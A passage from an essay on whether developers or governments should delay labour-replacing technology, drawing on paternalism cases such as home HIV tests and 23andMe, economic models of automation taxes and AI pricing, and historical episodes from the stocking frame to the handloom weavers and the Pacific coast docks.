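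The home HIV tests reached people whom clinics had missed. Katz, Golden and Stekler (2012) report in *Use of a home-use test to diagnose HIV infection in a sex partner* that Americans bought 174,316 home collection kits in the first year. About 0.9 per cent of the results were positive, and 49 per cent of the people who tested positive had never been tested before. If buyers used nearly all the kits, roughly 770 people learned from their first test that they had HIV. Fischer and colleagues found no reports of suicide linked to that year's testing.

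*A Review of the Evidence of Harm from Self-Tests* (Brown, Djimeu and Cameron, 2014) examined 49 articles on HIV self-testing. About a quarter mentioned the risk of suicide, but none reported a suicide. That is only moderately reassuring, because many researchers may not have looked. *Exploring social harms during distribution of HIV self‐testing kits* (Kumwenda, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) looked for harm in Malawi, where programmes had distributed 175,683 kits. It found no suicides and serious harm to 19 people, most of them spouses who separated after learning that only one partner had HIV.

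The number of harms found in Malawi depended heavily on how hard the researchers searched. When they relied on reports from the people handing out kits, they heard of one serious case among 128,423 kits. When they repeatedly interviewed 67 people, they found five, although they had deliberately included many couples in which only one partner was infected. The fairest comparison is between villages that used the same reporting system, which recorded six serious harms for 9,492 self-tests and six for 3,150 ordinary tests at health facilities. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that testing at home was more dangerous.

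The FDA may still have been right in 1988. Doctors could then do little for people with HIV, who might lose their jobs or homes if their status became known. Fortune accepts that the refusal might have been defensible at first, but argues that it became less so each year as treatment improved and hostility faded. It also criticises the FDA for discouraging the trials that could have shown whether the fears were justified.

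Concern for other people eventually became a reason to allow the tests too. In 2012, the FDA's advisers saw an estimate that OraQuick could prevent more than 4,000 new infections in its first year, about 8 per cent of the American total. Fortune calls that estimate "squishy". But even if the true figure was a quarter as large, each year of delay led to about 1,000 infections in people who might never have thought of buying a test.

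### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe sold kits that let customers mail in a saliva sample and receive health reports. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) told the company to stop marketing the service because it lacked approval or clearance. The letter noted that the company's website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. Bio-IT World's *FDA to 23andMe* (2013) reported that the agency was especially worried about results for drug responses and for the BRCA genes. Some BRCA variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, so a woman with a false positive might have her breasts removed unnecessarily, and a woman with a false negative might skip screening she needed.

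These fears concern direct harm from inaccurate results, and they justify at most soft paternalism, because customers couldn't make an informed choice if nobody had shown that the reports were reliable. In its reply, 23andMe (2013) admitted that it had not met the FDA's expectations on timing and communication. The FDA later allowed some reports, starting in 2015 with a test for carriers of a rare inherited disorder. In 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's, and in 2018 a report on three BRCA variants.

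The FDA's decision on the Alzheimer's report is the most revealing, because the disease had no cure and the news might frighten people. The FDA let adults decide for themselves whether to see the report once 23andMe had shown that the test was accurate and that customers could understand the results. A hard paternalist could have kept even an accurate report from them. Unlike Millenson in 1988, 23andMe could get its product approved by producing evidence.

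### South African television

South Africa began its television service in January 1976, when more than 130 countries already had one. In *The Devil in the Black Box*, Nixon describes how the ruling National Party kept television out to protect Afrikaner culture and white rule. Albert Hertzog, the minister responsible for broadcasting from 1958 to 1968, called it "spiritual dagga" (cannabis). Another nationalist politician, Jaap Marais, argued in 1969 that the country was as psychologically unprepared for television as it was technically unable to fly to the moon.

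Part of the case resembled the problem with the job-application service. Most programmes would have come from Britain and the United States, and advertisers might have spent less in Afrikaans newspapers. Each Afrikaans speaker might have enjoyed watching English programmes but regretted the effect on their language when everyone watched them. If Afrikaans speakers had wanted a delay for that reason, it would not have been paternalistic toward them. They could also have asked for subsidised Afrikaans programmes, which would have protected the language without depriving everyone else.

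But the government was also protecting its own power. Hertzog complained that advertising would make black Africans "dissatisfied with their lot", according to TechCentral's *This was South Africa's first-ever television broadcast*. Keeping people content with oppression is not acting for their good, so this part of the policy was not even paternalistic. Hertzog also claimed that television would be unfair to black South Africans because they would lack access to it. Nixon considers this claim disingenuous, although fewer than a tenth of black homes had electricity in the mid-1960s. Black South Africans could not vote the government out, so it had no basis for claiming their consent.

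The government could also have repeated some of its arguments forever. From 1953 it said it was waiting for the technology to improve. The opposition politician Helen Suzman replied that by this reasoning South Africa should have bought no aircraft for years because Concorde was coming. The government changed its mind for reasons that had little to do with whether viewers were ready. Afrikaner businesses wanted closer links with the rest of the world, and white South Africans resented missing the live broadcast of the 1969 moon landing. Officials also feared that families would soon receive foreign channels by satellite, and some now argued that the country needed its own television service as a defence.

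### Saying that society is not ready

Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, observes that paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they protect. A developer who says society is "not ready" for a capability invites suspicion of making the same assumption. Developers know more than the public about their own products, but they have no special knowledge of how much a bookkeeper values another three years of work or how much a shop owner values lower costs.

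Suppose the bookkeeping firm has finished its system and wants to wait three years before selling it. It could delay secretly or openly. If it chose to be open, it could announce that sales will begin on 1 January 2030, or sooner if the government introduces wage insurance. It could also publish its forecast of job losses and let an outside panel shorten the delay if the forecast proves wrong. The open delay treats people with more respect because it gives them reasons and a chance to answer them. Shop owners can challenge the forecast or look for another supplier, whereas a secret delay denies them these choices as well as the product.

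Openness alone doesn't justify a delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that officials who try to steer people's choices should do so openly, but Dworkin points out that people might still object to being manipulated by subliminal health messages on television even if the government announced them in advance. South African ministers defended the television ban in parliament for years, and the FDA published its policy on home HIV tests, but neither gave an end date or said what evidence would change the policy. Announcing a delay also doesn't secure people's consent, which would require some way of asking them.

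The firm might have a practical reason for secrecy, since an announcement could prompt a rival to build the same system and sell it first, which would defeat a delay meant to protect bookkeepers. But the firm could reveal roughly what such systems will soon be able to do without explaining how its own works. That would give bookkeepers and their employers time to prepare for such a system from any supplier.

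## How fast do economic models say labour-replacing technology should arrive?

Economists have studied this question with models in which a government, or a company that cares about more than profit, chooses how quickly machines replace workers. In several of these models, markets automate too fast while workers are still changing jobs, and a modest, temporary tax would help if the government can't compensate the losers directly. The models provide much less support for a developer keeping a useful product off the market.

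### Workers who can't borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the facts that displaced workers take a long time to settle in a new occupation and can't easily borrow in the meantime. Suppose a bookkeeper's pay falls from $60,000 to $35,000 when the automated system arrives, and after three years of searching and retraining, the bookkeeper starts a new job at $50,000. The bookkeeper would like to borrow against that future pay and spend about $45,000 a year throughout, but can't.

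A dollar is therefore worth more to the bookkeeper in the lean years than afterwards, about 1.4 times as much ($50,000 divided by $35,000) if equal percentage changes in income matter equally. The bookkeeper would thus give up $1.20 in year four for an extra dollar today. A slower rollout offers a similar trade, because it holds up bookkeepers' pay early on and postpones some of the extra output from automation. Companies ignore this when deciding how much to automate. They compare money now with money later at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who aren't short of cash. This is a pecuniary effect that causes real inefficiency, so Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation even if it does not want to redistribute income.

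The model is fitted to American wages since 1980, a period when machines and software were taking over routine jobs. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, peaks at 6.5 to 7 per cent after a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent, or $100 a year for a household that spends $50,000.

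An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), reported much larger effects. The best half-life was about 47 years, compared with 20 years without intervention, and the gain was 3.8 per cent, or 5.9 per cent for a government that also valued redistribution. Many settings changed between the versions, so no single one explains the difference, but the faster fall in wages is probably part of it. Relative wages in automated occupations fell by about 35 per cent within 15 years in the earlier version, but by only about 20 per cent in the published version, which follows the historical record more closely. Beraja and Zorzi also found in separate experiments that slowing automation does more good when the wage gap opens faster than it did historically. If AI cuts wages in five years instead of thirty, the published figures may understate the case for delay.

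The gain also depends on households' savings. When Beraja and Zorzi gave households in the earlier version much more in liquid savings, it fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent. Driverless vehicles and automated tills tend to displace people who live from pay cheque to pay cheque, while AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. On this argument, the case for a slow rollout is stronger for taxi drivers with no savings than for lawyers who own houses.

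The published results allow for a progressive income tax and for unemployment benefits worth 40 per cent of former pay, but not for payments large and precise enough to remove displaced workers' need to borrow. A government that could make such payments would have no reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to give the average displaced worker about $19,000 to do as much good as a tax on automation, at a total cost of $1.1 trillion. In 2022, Congress budgeted $551 million for its programme for workers harmed by trade. The comparison shows that full compensation is politically unlikely, but most of the $1.1 trillion would pass from some people to others, so it doesn't show that compensation is wasteful.

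### Taxing a technology or holding it back

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also recommend a temporary tax, mainly because it moves income towards people who have had bad luck. In their model, machines suddenly become able to do the work of some trades more cheaply, and each year a fixed share of the workers in those trades manages to leave. The best tax is high while the technology is pushing wages down strongly, the affected workers are much poorer than everyone else and many of them have not yet left, and it falls to zero as they leave.

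They applied the model to American routine jobs, such as data entry. Incomes of the affected workers fell by about 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best response would have been a tax on automation technology of 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995, declining afterwards. In the scenario with the quickest phase-out, the tax would have fallen to 1 per cent by 2020. This policy would have cancelled the affected workers' losses over the whole period, and might have left them slightly better off than without automation.

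In the basic version of this model, the government can help displaced workers only by taxing the technology. If it could pay those workers directly, without paying anyone else, the best tax would be zero. Lehr and Restrepo also consider a government that can expand its general safety net but can't tell whether someone lost income to a machine or chose to work less. A temporary tax is still useful in that case, because it raises wages only in the trades that the technology has hit. But if higher wages encourage people to stay in a shrinking trade, the government should remove the tax sooner.

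A tax on a technology can have the same effect on wages as delaying it, but the tax also raises revenue. Suppose competing firms sell the bookkeeping system at its running cost of $30,000. The government could add a tax of $3,000, or the developers could hold back their latest version and sell an older one that needs $33,000 of computing to do the same work. Employers pay $33,000 either way, so bookkeepers who compete with the system can also earn $33,000. Under the tax, the government collects $3,000 for every system in use and can spend it on bookkeepers or anybody else. With the older version, the extra $3,000 goes on electricity and computer time that the latest version would have saved.

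The tax deters some employers, but the system was barely worth $30,000 to them, so society loses little when they don't buy it. For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo estimated no gain from slower technological progress, even if the government did nothing else to help. In their model, faster progress always makes society better off once the best tax is in place.

This is a problem for a developer that wants to help workers by waiting, because a delay raises no money for anyone. Releasing the product at a high price would at least raise money, though it would go to shareholders unless the developer gave it away. Beraja and Zorzi also slow automation with a tax, so their results don't show that withholding a product would do good either.

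A few governments have taken small steps towards such taxes. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced a tax credit for automation, Nevada taxes transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva proposed a tax on shops with automated tills. They add that American tax rules seem to favour automation, so a government could begin by temporarily cutting subsidies. Officials can easily recognise an automated till, but would find it harder to tell which AI software replaces workers and which helps them.

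*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best tax on robots is zero in its main case. This is the best tax once the economy has settled down, and by that stage Beraja and Zorzi's tax and Lehr and Restrepo's tax have also fallen to about zero, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

### Going slowly to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give a reason for going slowly that would apply even if every displaced worker could borrow. Society doesn't know at first whether a technology is harmful and may be unable to give it up later, as in Collingridge's dilemma. The harms they consider include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks.

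In the main example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and the damage in each industry that uses the technology is between one and five times what the technology produces there. Half of those industries can't switch back to the old technology. The chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without harm, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Industries should therefore adopt it one after another, starting with those where it could do least damage.

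A new technology should take about 40 years to reach every industry if its productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its harms would also be greater, and because its long-run benefits are so large that starting a few years later loses only a small part of them.

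These long waits depend heavily on the assumptions. In the example, the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so society loses very little by waiting at first. Suppose it started out twice as productive, grew 0.6 points faster and was otherwise the same. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition for adoption, about a quarter of industries should then adopt it immediately and the rest within about 23 years.

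The example also assumes damage at least as large as everything the new technology produces, whereas bookkeepers can't lose more than their pay. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-growing technology should spread sooner. Their slowest timetables therefore suit a threat to democracy better than a fall in bookkeepers' wages.

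Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the harm as time passes, regardless of how many industries use the technology. That may be reasonable for some kinds of misuse, which experts can recognise early. But effects on wages appear only once employers use the product, so a developer would learn more by releasing it to a few industries than by waiting. They mention such experiments as a subject for future research.

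*Regulating Transformative Technologies* mainly considers taxes and temporary bans. The ideal tax would differ by industry and equal the expected harm that each industry's firms ignore. A single tax on all industries would slow adoption but not change its order, so the industries that profit most would still adopt first, even though they may do the most harm. The government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others use it freely. A developer could imitate this through its licence terms. It might first let employers use the bookkeeping system only on backlogs that nobody has time to clear, and later on work that their staff now do. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out rules about how people use a technology, and accept that faster adoption could be best if such rules prevented the harm.

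Uncertainty about future rules can discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites research on medical implants. Patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after manufacturers seemed likely to become liable for more of the harm their products caused. A government that wants slower adoption should therefore announce its timetable early.

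### How a firm should set its price

In the models so far, a government makes the decisions. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead ask what a company should do if it cares about society as well as profit and is the only seller of an AI that can replace a certain kind of worker. Its main decision is what price to charge, because fewer employers switch to the AI when the price is high. According to the paper's disclosure, Restrepo belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

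The simplest case is a firm that wants only profit. Let P be its price, MC its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) and q the number of units it sells. One more sale earns the firm P − MC. But to find another buyer it has to lower the price slightly for everyone, by an amount d, which costs it q × d on the units it was already selling. It should keep expanding until the gain and the loss are equal:

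P − MC = q × d

Dividing both sides by P gives (P − MC)/P = qd/P. The right-hand side equals 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the firm's sales fall when its price rises by 1 per cent. So (P − MC)/P = 1/ε, which is Lerner's rule. If ε is 4, a quarter of the price is profit over marginal cost.

A firm with social aims also considers how the price cut affects other people. Its customers gain the qd that it loses. If the firm values a dollar for the average household at μ dollars of profit, where μ is less than 1, it should count its own loss as only (1 − μ)qd.

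The price cut also lowers the pay of the n people who still do the work themselves, because employers won't pay them more than the AI costs. Together they lose nd, and the people who buy their work gain the same amount. These changes cancel if the firm values a dollar equally for everyone. If the workers' households are poorer than average, the firm adds μgnd to the cost of cutting its price, where g measures how much more it values a dollar for them than for the average household. If they are richer than average, g is negative. The firm may also dislike any fall in workers' pay, whatever their income. It then adds λnd/w, where λ is the weight it gives to stability and w is the household's previous income from work.

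Putting these together, the firm should expand until

P − MC = d × [(1 − μ)q + μgn + λn/w]

Dividing by P as before gives Lehr and Restrepo's rule:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε, where M = 1 − μ + μg(n/q) + λ(n/q)/w

| Part of M | Motive | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Profit | On its own, gives the full monopoly price |
| −μ | Access | Lowers it, so that more people can use the AI |
| μg(n/q) | Distribution | Raises it if the AI competes with poorer households, lowers it if they are richer |
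| λ(n/q)/w | Stability | Raises it, especially when the workers have low incomes |

The firm charges the profit-maximising price when M is 1 and sells at cost when M is 0. The stability part follows Corden's principle that large falls in income are bad even for people who are well off. Distribution and stability both depend on n/q, the number of human workers per unit of AI work, so they matter less as workers leave the trade and as use of the AI grows.

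### The bookkeepers' case in numbers

In Lehr and Restrepo's base case, the AI does a job for half the cost of a worker, as the bookkeeping system does. If the old wage and the old workforce are both set to 1, the AI's cost is 0.5. If the elasticity of demand for bookkeeping as a whole is 3, and Q is the total amount of bookkeeping that people and the AI do together, employers will pay 1/Q^(1/3) per unit.

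At first, people still supply 1 unit and the AI supplies the other Q − 1. People keep supplying their unit when the price changes, so any fall in demand comes entirely out of the firm's sales. That makes the firm's own elasticity larger than 3. It equals 3Q/(Q − 1), so 1/ε is (1 − 1/Q)/3. A firm that wants only profit therefore has to solve

1 − 0.5Q^(1/3) = (1 − 1/Q)/3

The left-hand side is (P − MC)/P. Solving the equation gives a Q of about 3.5 and a price of about 0.66 times the old wage. For bookkeepers who used to earn $60,000, the price is $39,400, which is 31 per cent above the AI's cost. Lehr and Restrepo report a markup of about 32 per cent.

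The next table applies the same method to other firms. It uses Lehr and Restrepo's weights of 0.5 for μ and λ, which mean the firm would give up $1 of profit to provide the average household with $2, or to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2. It leaves out distribution, which makes little difference for people with middle incomes.

| What the firm values | M | Total output | Price | Markup over cost |
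|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and stability | 1.25 | 3.0 | $41,600 | 39% |
| Profit only | 1 | 3.5 | $39,400 | 31% |
| Profit, access and stability | 0.64 | 4.6 | $36,000 | 20% |
| Profit and access | 0.5 | 5.2 | $34,700 | 16% |
| Selling at cost | 0 | 8.0 | $30,000 | 0% |

The remaining bookkeepers' pay equals the price. Even the firm that cares most about stability lets their pay fall by almost a third, leaving it only $2,200 higher than a firm that cares only about profit would. For a firm that values profit and access, Lehr and Restrepo round the markup to about 15 per cent.

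### Cashiers and economists

Lehr and Restrepo repeated the calculation for 525 American occupations, assuming an AI could do each one's work at half the cost. A firm with all four motives would at first charge a markup of 33 per cent on an AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and 15 per cent on one that replaces the highest-paid. Even for the lowest-paid workers, its markup would be roughly the same as a profit-maximiser's. Over the following decades its markup would settle at 20 per cent for every occupation. A profit-maximiser would raise its markup to 50 per cent, because it would no longer face competition from human workers.

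They also considered a government planner who controls the supply of AI and gives stability as much weight as the firm does, but values a dollar of profit no more than a dollar for anyone else. This planner would choose a markup of 7 per cent at the bottom and less than 1 per cent at the top, and would reduce both to zero over time. Even a planner who worries about disruption would therefore make AI cheaper than a monopolist would, and so let it spread faster.

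Concern for the poor has little effect on these prices. Cashiers have one of the lowest-paid jobs in the United States, but their households range from the very poorest to the 70th percentile of income, with an average at the 42nd. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so higher pay for cashiers doesn't reach them. Lehr and Restrepo used the American tax system to infer how much a dollar is worth to richer and poorer households. Using those values, an extra dollar for people in the lowest-paid jobs is worth only about one cent more than a dollar for the average household.

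The rich are easier to identify by their jobs than the poor are. The average economist lives in a household at the 90th percentile, and an extra dollar for people in the best-paid jobs is worth about 12 cents less than average. When Lehr and Restrepo made the firm's concern for inequality ten times stronger, markups rose by only one percentage point for the lowest-paid jobs but halved for the best-paid. Their results therefore support low markups on automated lawyers more clearly than high markups on automated cashiers.

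### Why market power already slows release

A monopolist restricts sales to keep its price high, which protects workers even if that isn't its aim. In the table, bookkeepers earn $9,400 more under a profit-seeking monopolist than they would if the system were sold at cost. Raising the price further would take more from employers than it gave to bookkeepers. Suppose the monopolist adds another $1,000 to its price to help the 100,000 bookkeepers, who together gain $100 million a year. Employers lose about $340 million, or $3.40 for each dollar the bookkeepers gain, because they pay more for both human and automated bookkeeping and buy less of it. The firm gains nothing, because its profit was already at its maximum.

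Protecting the bookkeepers costs much less if the system was selling at cost and the government adds a $1,000 tax. The bookkeepers gain the same $100 million and employers lose about $760 million, but the government collects about $625 million, so the net loss is less than $40 million. This is why Lehr and Restrepo could recommend a tax on automation in 2024, in a paper where the technology sold at cost, and then argue in 2025 that a powerful AI company should charge less.

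Competition also strengthens the case for restraint, because it lowers prices. Under Lehr and Restrepo's formula for competing firms, two sellers that care only about profit would charge $34,700, the same as a single firm that valued access. Four would charge about $32,300. At such prices most employers who could benefit already have the system, so a firm or government loses less by giving weight to workers. The leading AI developers are usually only months apart, which suggests that their market is closer to this case than to monopoly. But a firm with close rivals also has the least power to keep prices up by itself.

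A weak safety net also strengthens the case. If taxes and benefits replace 40 cents of every dollar that workers lose, a $10,000 fall in pay costs a bookkeeper only $6,000. If they evened out incomes completely, distribution and stability would drop out of the formula, and the firm could concentrate on access. It could do the same with an AI that makes something new, such as a protein no laboratory could design before. In this model, such an AI takes nobody's job, so the firm has no social reason to charge much more than cost.

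The two approaches give different results for very powerful technology. Lehr and Restrepo find that if the AI costs only a fifth as much as a worker, concern for workers hardly affects the best price. A cheaper AI does far more work, so its benefits grow, while the number of bookkeepers to protect stays at 100,000. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the opposite conclusion for large harms, because they assume the damage grows with the technology's power. Which result applies to advanced AI depends on whether it disrupts only the pay of the workers it replaces or also the institutions that everybody relies on.

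### What the pricing model leaves out

Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4 per cent of the remaining workers leave a disrupted occupation each year, so half have left after 17 years. Their earlier estimates in *Optimal Gradualism* were lower: 2.7 per cent a year for routine jobs and 1.8 per cent for industries exposed to Chinese imports. At those rates, it would take 26 and 39 years respectively for half the workers to leave. Retirement alone would remove 2.5 per cent of bookkeepers in the first year. If workers are as slow to move as the earlier estimates suggest, a firm that cares about stability should keep its prices high for longer.

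The numerical results also treat each occupation separately. In the calculation for bookkeepers, for example, those who leave find work in other occupations, where wages stay the same. If AI disrupted many occupations at once, displaced workers would also push down wages in the ones they moved to, and the total losses could be much larger than the sum of the losses calculated separately for the 525 occupations.

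Some of the model's assumptions strengthen the case for access. With an elasticity of 3, employers buy three and a half times as much bookkeeping as before, even at the monopoly price, which seems a lot for a service that most businesses need in fairly fixed amounts. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would buy about 70 per cent more, and raising the price to help bookkeepers would cost employers about $1.70 for each dollar the bookkeepers gained, instead of $3.40. The model also gives every dollar of lost pay equal weight, although someone whose pay has already halved will probably suffer more from losing the next $1,000 than from losing the first.

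The model leaves out the cost of developing the AI, which makes very low prices look more attractive than they are. A firm that sold every system at its running cost would never recover what it spent on training. A private developer may therefore be unable to follow the planner's advice, though a government could pay for the research and then require a low price.

Restrepo's position at Anthropic is relevant when judging the conclusions, but anyone can check the algebra, and the conclusions only partly suit AI companies. These companies would welcome the argument against taxing powerful AI firms, but would be less pleased to hear that they should give up about half of their markup.

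The model's most serious omission is political backlash. Lehr and Restrepo say that a firm might value stability in order to reduce public discontent, but the weight they give it is illustrative, not an estimate of how people would react, and discontent has no consequences in the model. Hundreds of thousands of people who lost a third of their pay might vote for a government that banned the technology, which would also deprive their employers and customers of its benefits. A firm that expected such a reaction could have good reason to charge more or release more slowly than these figures suggest.

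## What happened when labour-saving technology was delayed or phased in?

Inventors have rarely held back labour-saving machines, because they wanted to sell them. Rulers, guilds, unions and legislatures have often tried to delay their adoption. Some used the extra time to help workers move or retire, while others only kept the old jobs going for longer.

| Case | Who decided | What they did | Length of delay |
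|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking frame, England | Elizabeth I | Reportedly refused the inventor a patent | No clear delay |
| Handloom weaving, Britain | Parliament | Refused to protect weavers' pay | None by law, though power looms spread slowly |
| Pacific coast docks, United States | Union and employers | Swapped restrictive work rules for money and guarantees | The rules had slowed change for about 25 years |
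| Small-firm products, India | Government | Kept large factories out of many products | Up to 48 years |
| Atlantic and Gulf coast docks, United States | Union and employers | Barred full automation | Until at least September 2030 |

### The stocking frame

According to a popular story, William Lee showed Elizabeth I a stocking-knitting machine in 1589, and she refused him a patent because the machine would take work from her poor subjects and make them beggars. The World Bank repeated the story in 2019. Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) traced the Queen's supposed words to an 1831 book by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who wanted the government to protect textile workers. One of the three people Henson credited began his apprenticeship in 1711, 122 years after the supposed meeting.

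The documents from Lee's lifetime contain much less detail. The earliest is a partnership agreement of 6 June 1600, according to Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024). Others show Lee joining the London Weavers' Company in 1609 and working in Rouen by 1612. A county history of 1677 describes Lee or his brother appearing before the Queen with the frame, but the passage quoted in Buckland's *William Lee & the Stocking Frame* doesn't mention a refusal. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017), the historian Joan Thirsk found no documentary evidence that Elizabeth discouraged Lee to protect knitters, and suspected that the story was "a garbled version of the truth".

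Even in Henson's version, jobs were only part of the Queen's reason. She said she might have granted a patent for silk stockings, which few people wore, but would not give one man a monopoly over everybody's stockings. Parliament was already angry about the monopolies she had granted on salt, iron and other everyday goods.

If the Queen did refuse Lee a monopoly on his machine, her refusal would not have banned it. Lee and anyone able to copy the machine could still have used it, so hand knitters would have gained little protection.

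The frame spread slowly at first, possibly because of technical problems. Early versions reportedly knitted 8 stitches to the inch, while surviving hand-knitted stockings from the period have 15 to 25. By 1657 the machine had more than 2,000 parts. England had about 650 frames that year, roughly 8,000 in 1727 and 14,000 by 1750. These numbers cast doubt on the claim in Brandt's *How do governments shape the course of innovation* that the frame was not widely adopted for two centuries, a delay the economist Daron Acemoglu attributes to politics.

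### The handloom weavers

British handloom weavers did ask for protection, and Parliament refused it. Their case is far better documented than Lee's. In *Hand-loom Weavers*, an 1835 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, John Maxwell spoke for a minimum-wage bill. He described a weaver whose weekly pay had fallen by almost 80 per cent, from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5s 6d in 1834, although he now worked two hours longer each day. Flour had become cheaper, but the weaver's weekly pay bought only 81 pounds of it, down from 281.

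One weaver can't represent a whole trade, and Maxwell chaired a committee that called witnesses sympathetic to his cause. The comparison also starts during a boom in handloom weaving. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* quotes an April 1826 *Manchester Guardian* report of extremely low pay for weaving calico, a plain cotton cloth.

Power looms caused only part of this fall. By 1813, when Britain had about 2,400 of them, weavers' pay had already fallen far below its peak, partly because so many people had entered the trade. The number of power looms rose to about 55,000 in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, called the change from hand looms to power looms "gradual but certain".

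Maxwell's bill would have set a minimum wage, as his committee had recommended. Charles Poulett Thomson, speaking for the government, replied that a minimum wage would remove none of the causes of distress the committee had listed, including machinery, taxes and exports of British yarn. He thought that fixing wages in one trade would lead to fixing them in every trade, and that the weavers themselves would suffer most. Parliament had heard similar pleas in 1811, when a committee found "insuperable objections" to every suggestion from petitioners in the textile districts, according to Hansard.

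Maxwell told the House that when weavers' wages rose, manufacturers brought in machinery to avoid paying them, which gave his opponents a good argument. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, an official investigator named Jelinger Symons observed a few years later that many fabrics were still woven by hand only because weavers' labour was so cheap. A minimum wage could therefore have led manufacturers to replace the weavers faster, unless Parliament had also restricted power looms.

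The government set up a Royal Commission under the economist Nassau Senior in 1837. In 1841 the commission reported that too many handloom weavers were competing for the available work and that a law could not fix this. It advised weavers to leave the trade and keep children out of it. One of its investigators wrote that the weaver's best friends would "advise and assist him" to move to other work, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. *The Industrial Revolution* also concludes that the government was right not to intervene, because handloom weaving was "already doomed".

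That reasoning is a stronger argument against a minimum wage than against other kinds of help. Maxwell had pointed out that farming already had too many workers and that unions in other trades kept weavers out. William Hickson, a member of the commission, found that young weavers were either earning more or leaving. He also found that many old weavers had failing sight and nobody to support them, so advice to leave the trade was of little use to them.

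Another MP, William Gillon, suggested giving the weavers £20 million, the sum Parliament had voted to compensate slave owners in the West Indies. With about 400,000 handloom weavers in the country, this would have come to £50 each, or three and a half years' pay at 5s 6d a week. An old weaver could have stopped work and lived on that for a while, and a younger one could have moved to a town with better work. Parliament made no such grant. Manufacturers and buyers of cheap cloth gained from the power loom, and the weavers bore much of the loss.

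### Did rulers stop machines because they feared riots?

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked machines that replaced workers, because they had little to gain from the machines and feared that displaced workers would rebel. In Britain, merchants and manufacturers then gained political power, and the government began to worry more about foreign competitors than about angry craftsmen. When the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made the offence punishable by death and the government sent thousands of soldiers to stop them.

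Lee's story, one of Frey's examples, is too poorly documented to support the theory. In another, which Suetonius recorded only decades later, the Roman emperor Vespasian paid an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but declined to use it, saying he had to feed his people. The ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, is a better example. After ribbon weavers protested, an imperial edict banned it in the German lands in 1685.

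The historian S. R. Epstein had already disputed part of this account in a 1998 article about craft guilds. He argued that guilds existed mainly to train apprentices, that they often helped new techniques spread, and that their opposition rarely kept a useful technique out for long. A craftsman who met resistance in one town could take an invention to another. Epstein accepted that guilds sometimes fought machines that made their skills worthless, so he and Frey disagree mostly about how often resistance worked.

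The weavers' case suggests that fear of unrest was not enough to make the government hold back the machines. For three days in April 1826, crowds attacked power looms across Lancashire. Some local manufacturers then tried to introduce a minimum wage, but the government would not enforce it. In December 1837, with the Royal Commission already at work, an MP was still asking for laws to raise weavers' wages or cut their taxes, according to Hansard. The government protected the machines even though it had good reason to fear the weavers, many of whom joined the more militant wing of the Chartists, a movement for working men's votes. This fits Frey's account of why Britain changed, but it means that we can predict little from the threat of riots unless we also know how much a government gains from the technology.

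Frey's theory is also hard to test, because a machine that a ruler suppressed may have left no record. A good anecdote about a ruler is more likely to survive than an account of a machine that people quietly adopted or that never worked well enough to sell.

### The Pacific coast docks

Dockworkers on the American Pacific coast had much more bargaining power than the weavers. After a strike in 1934 they won control over hiring, and their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, enforced rules that kept more people at work. One rule limited the weight of each crane load. Another required dockworkers to take goods that arrived stacked on a pallet off it and stack them again.

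By the late 1950s the union's president, Harry Bridges, thought the dockworkers would eventually lose a fight against machines, so he preferred that the union give up its work rules in return for money while employers would still pay. The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. Employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an earlier deal, this made a fund of $29 million. In return, employers could bring in machines and use smaller gangs, provided the work remained safe and did not become too onerous.

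The agreement gave fully registered dockworkers three main protections:

- Employers would not lay them off because of mechanisation.
- If machines reduced the available work, the fund would top up their pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week. This did not apply if work fell because of a trade slump.
- A dockworker with 25 years' service would receive $7,920 on retiring at 65, or could retire at 62 and take the money in monthly payments of $220.

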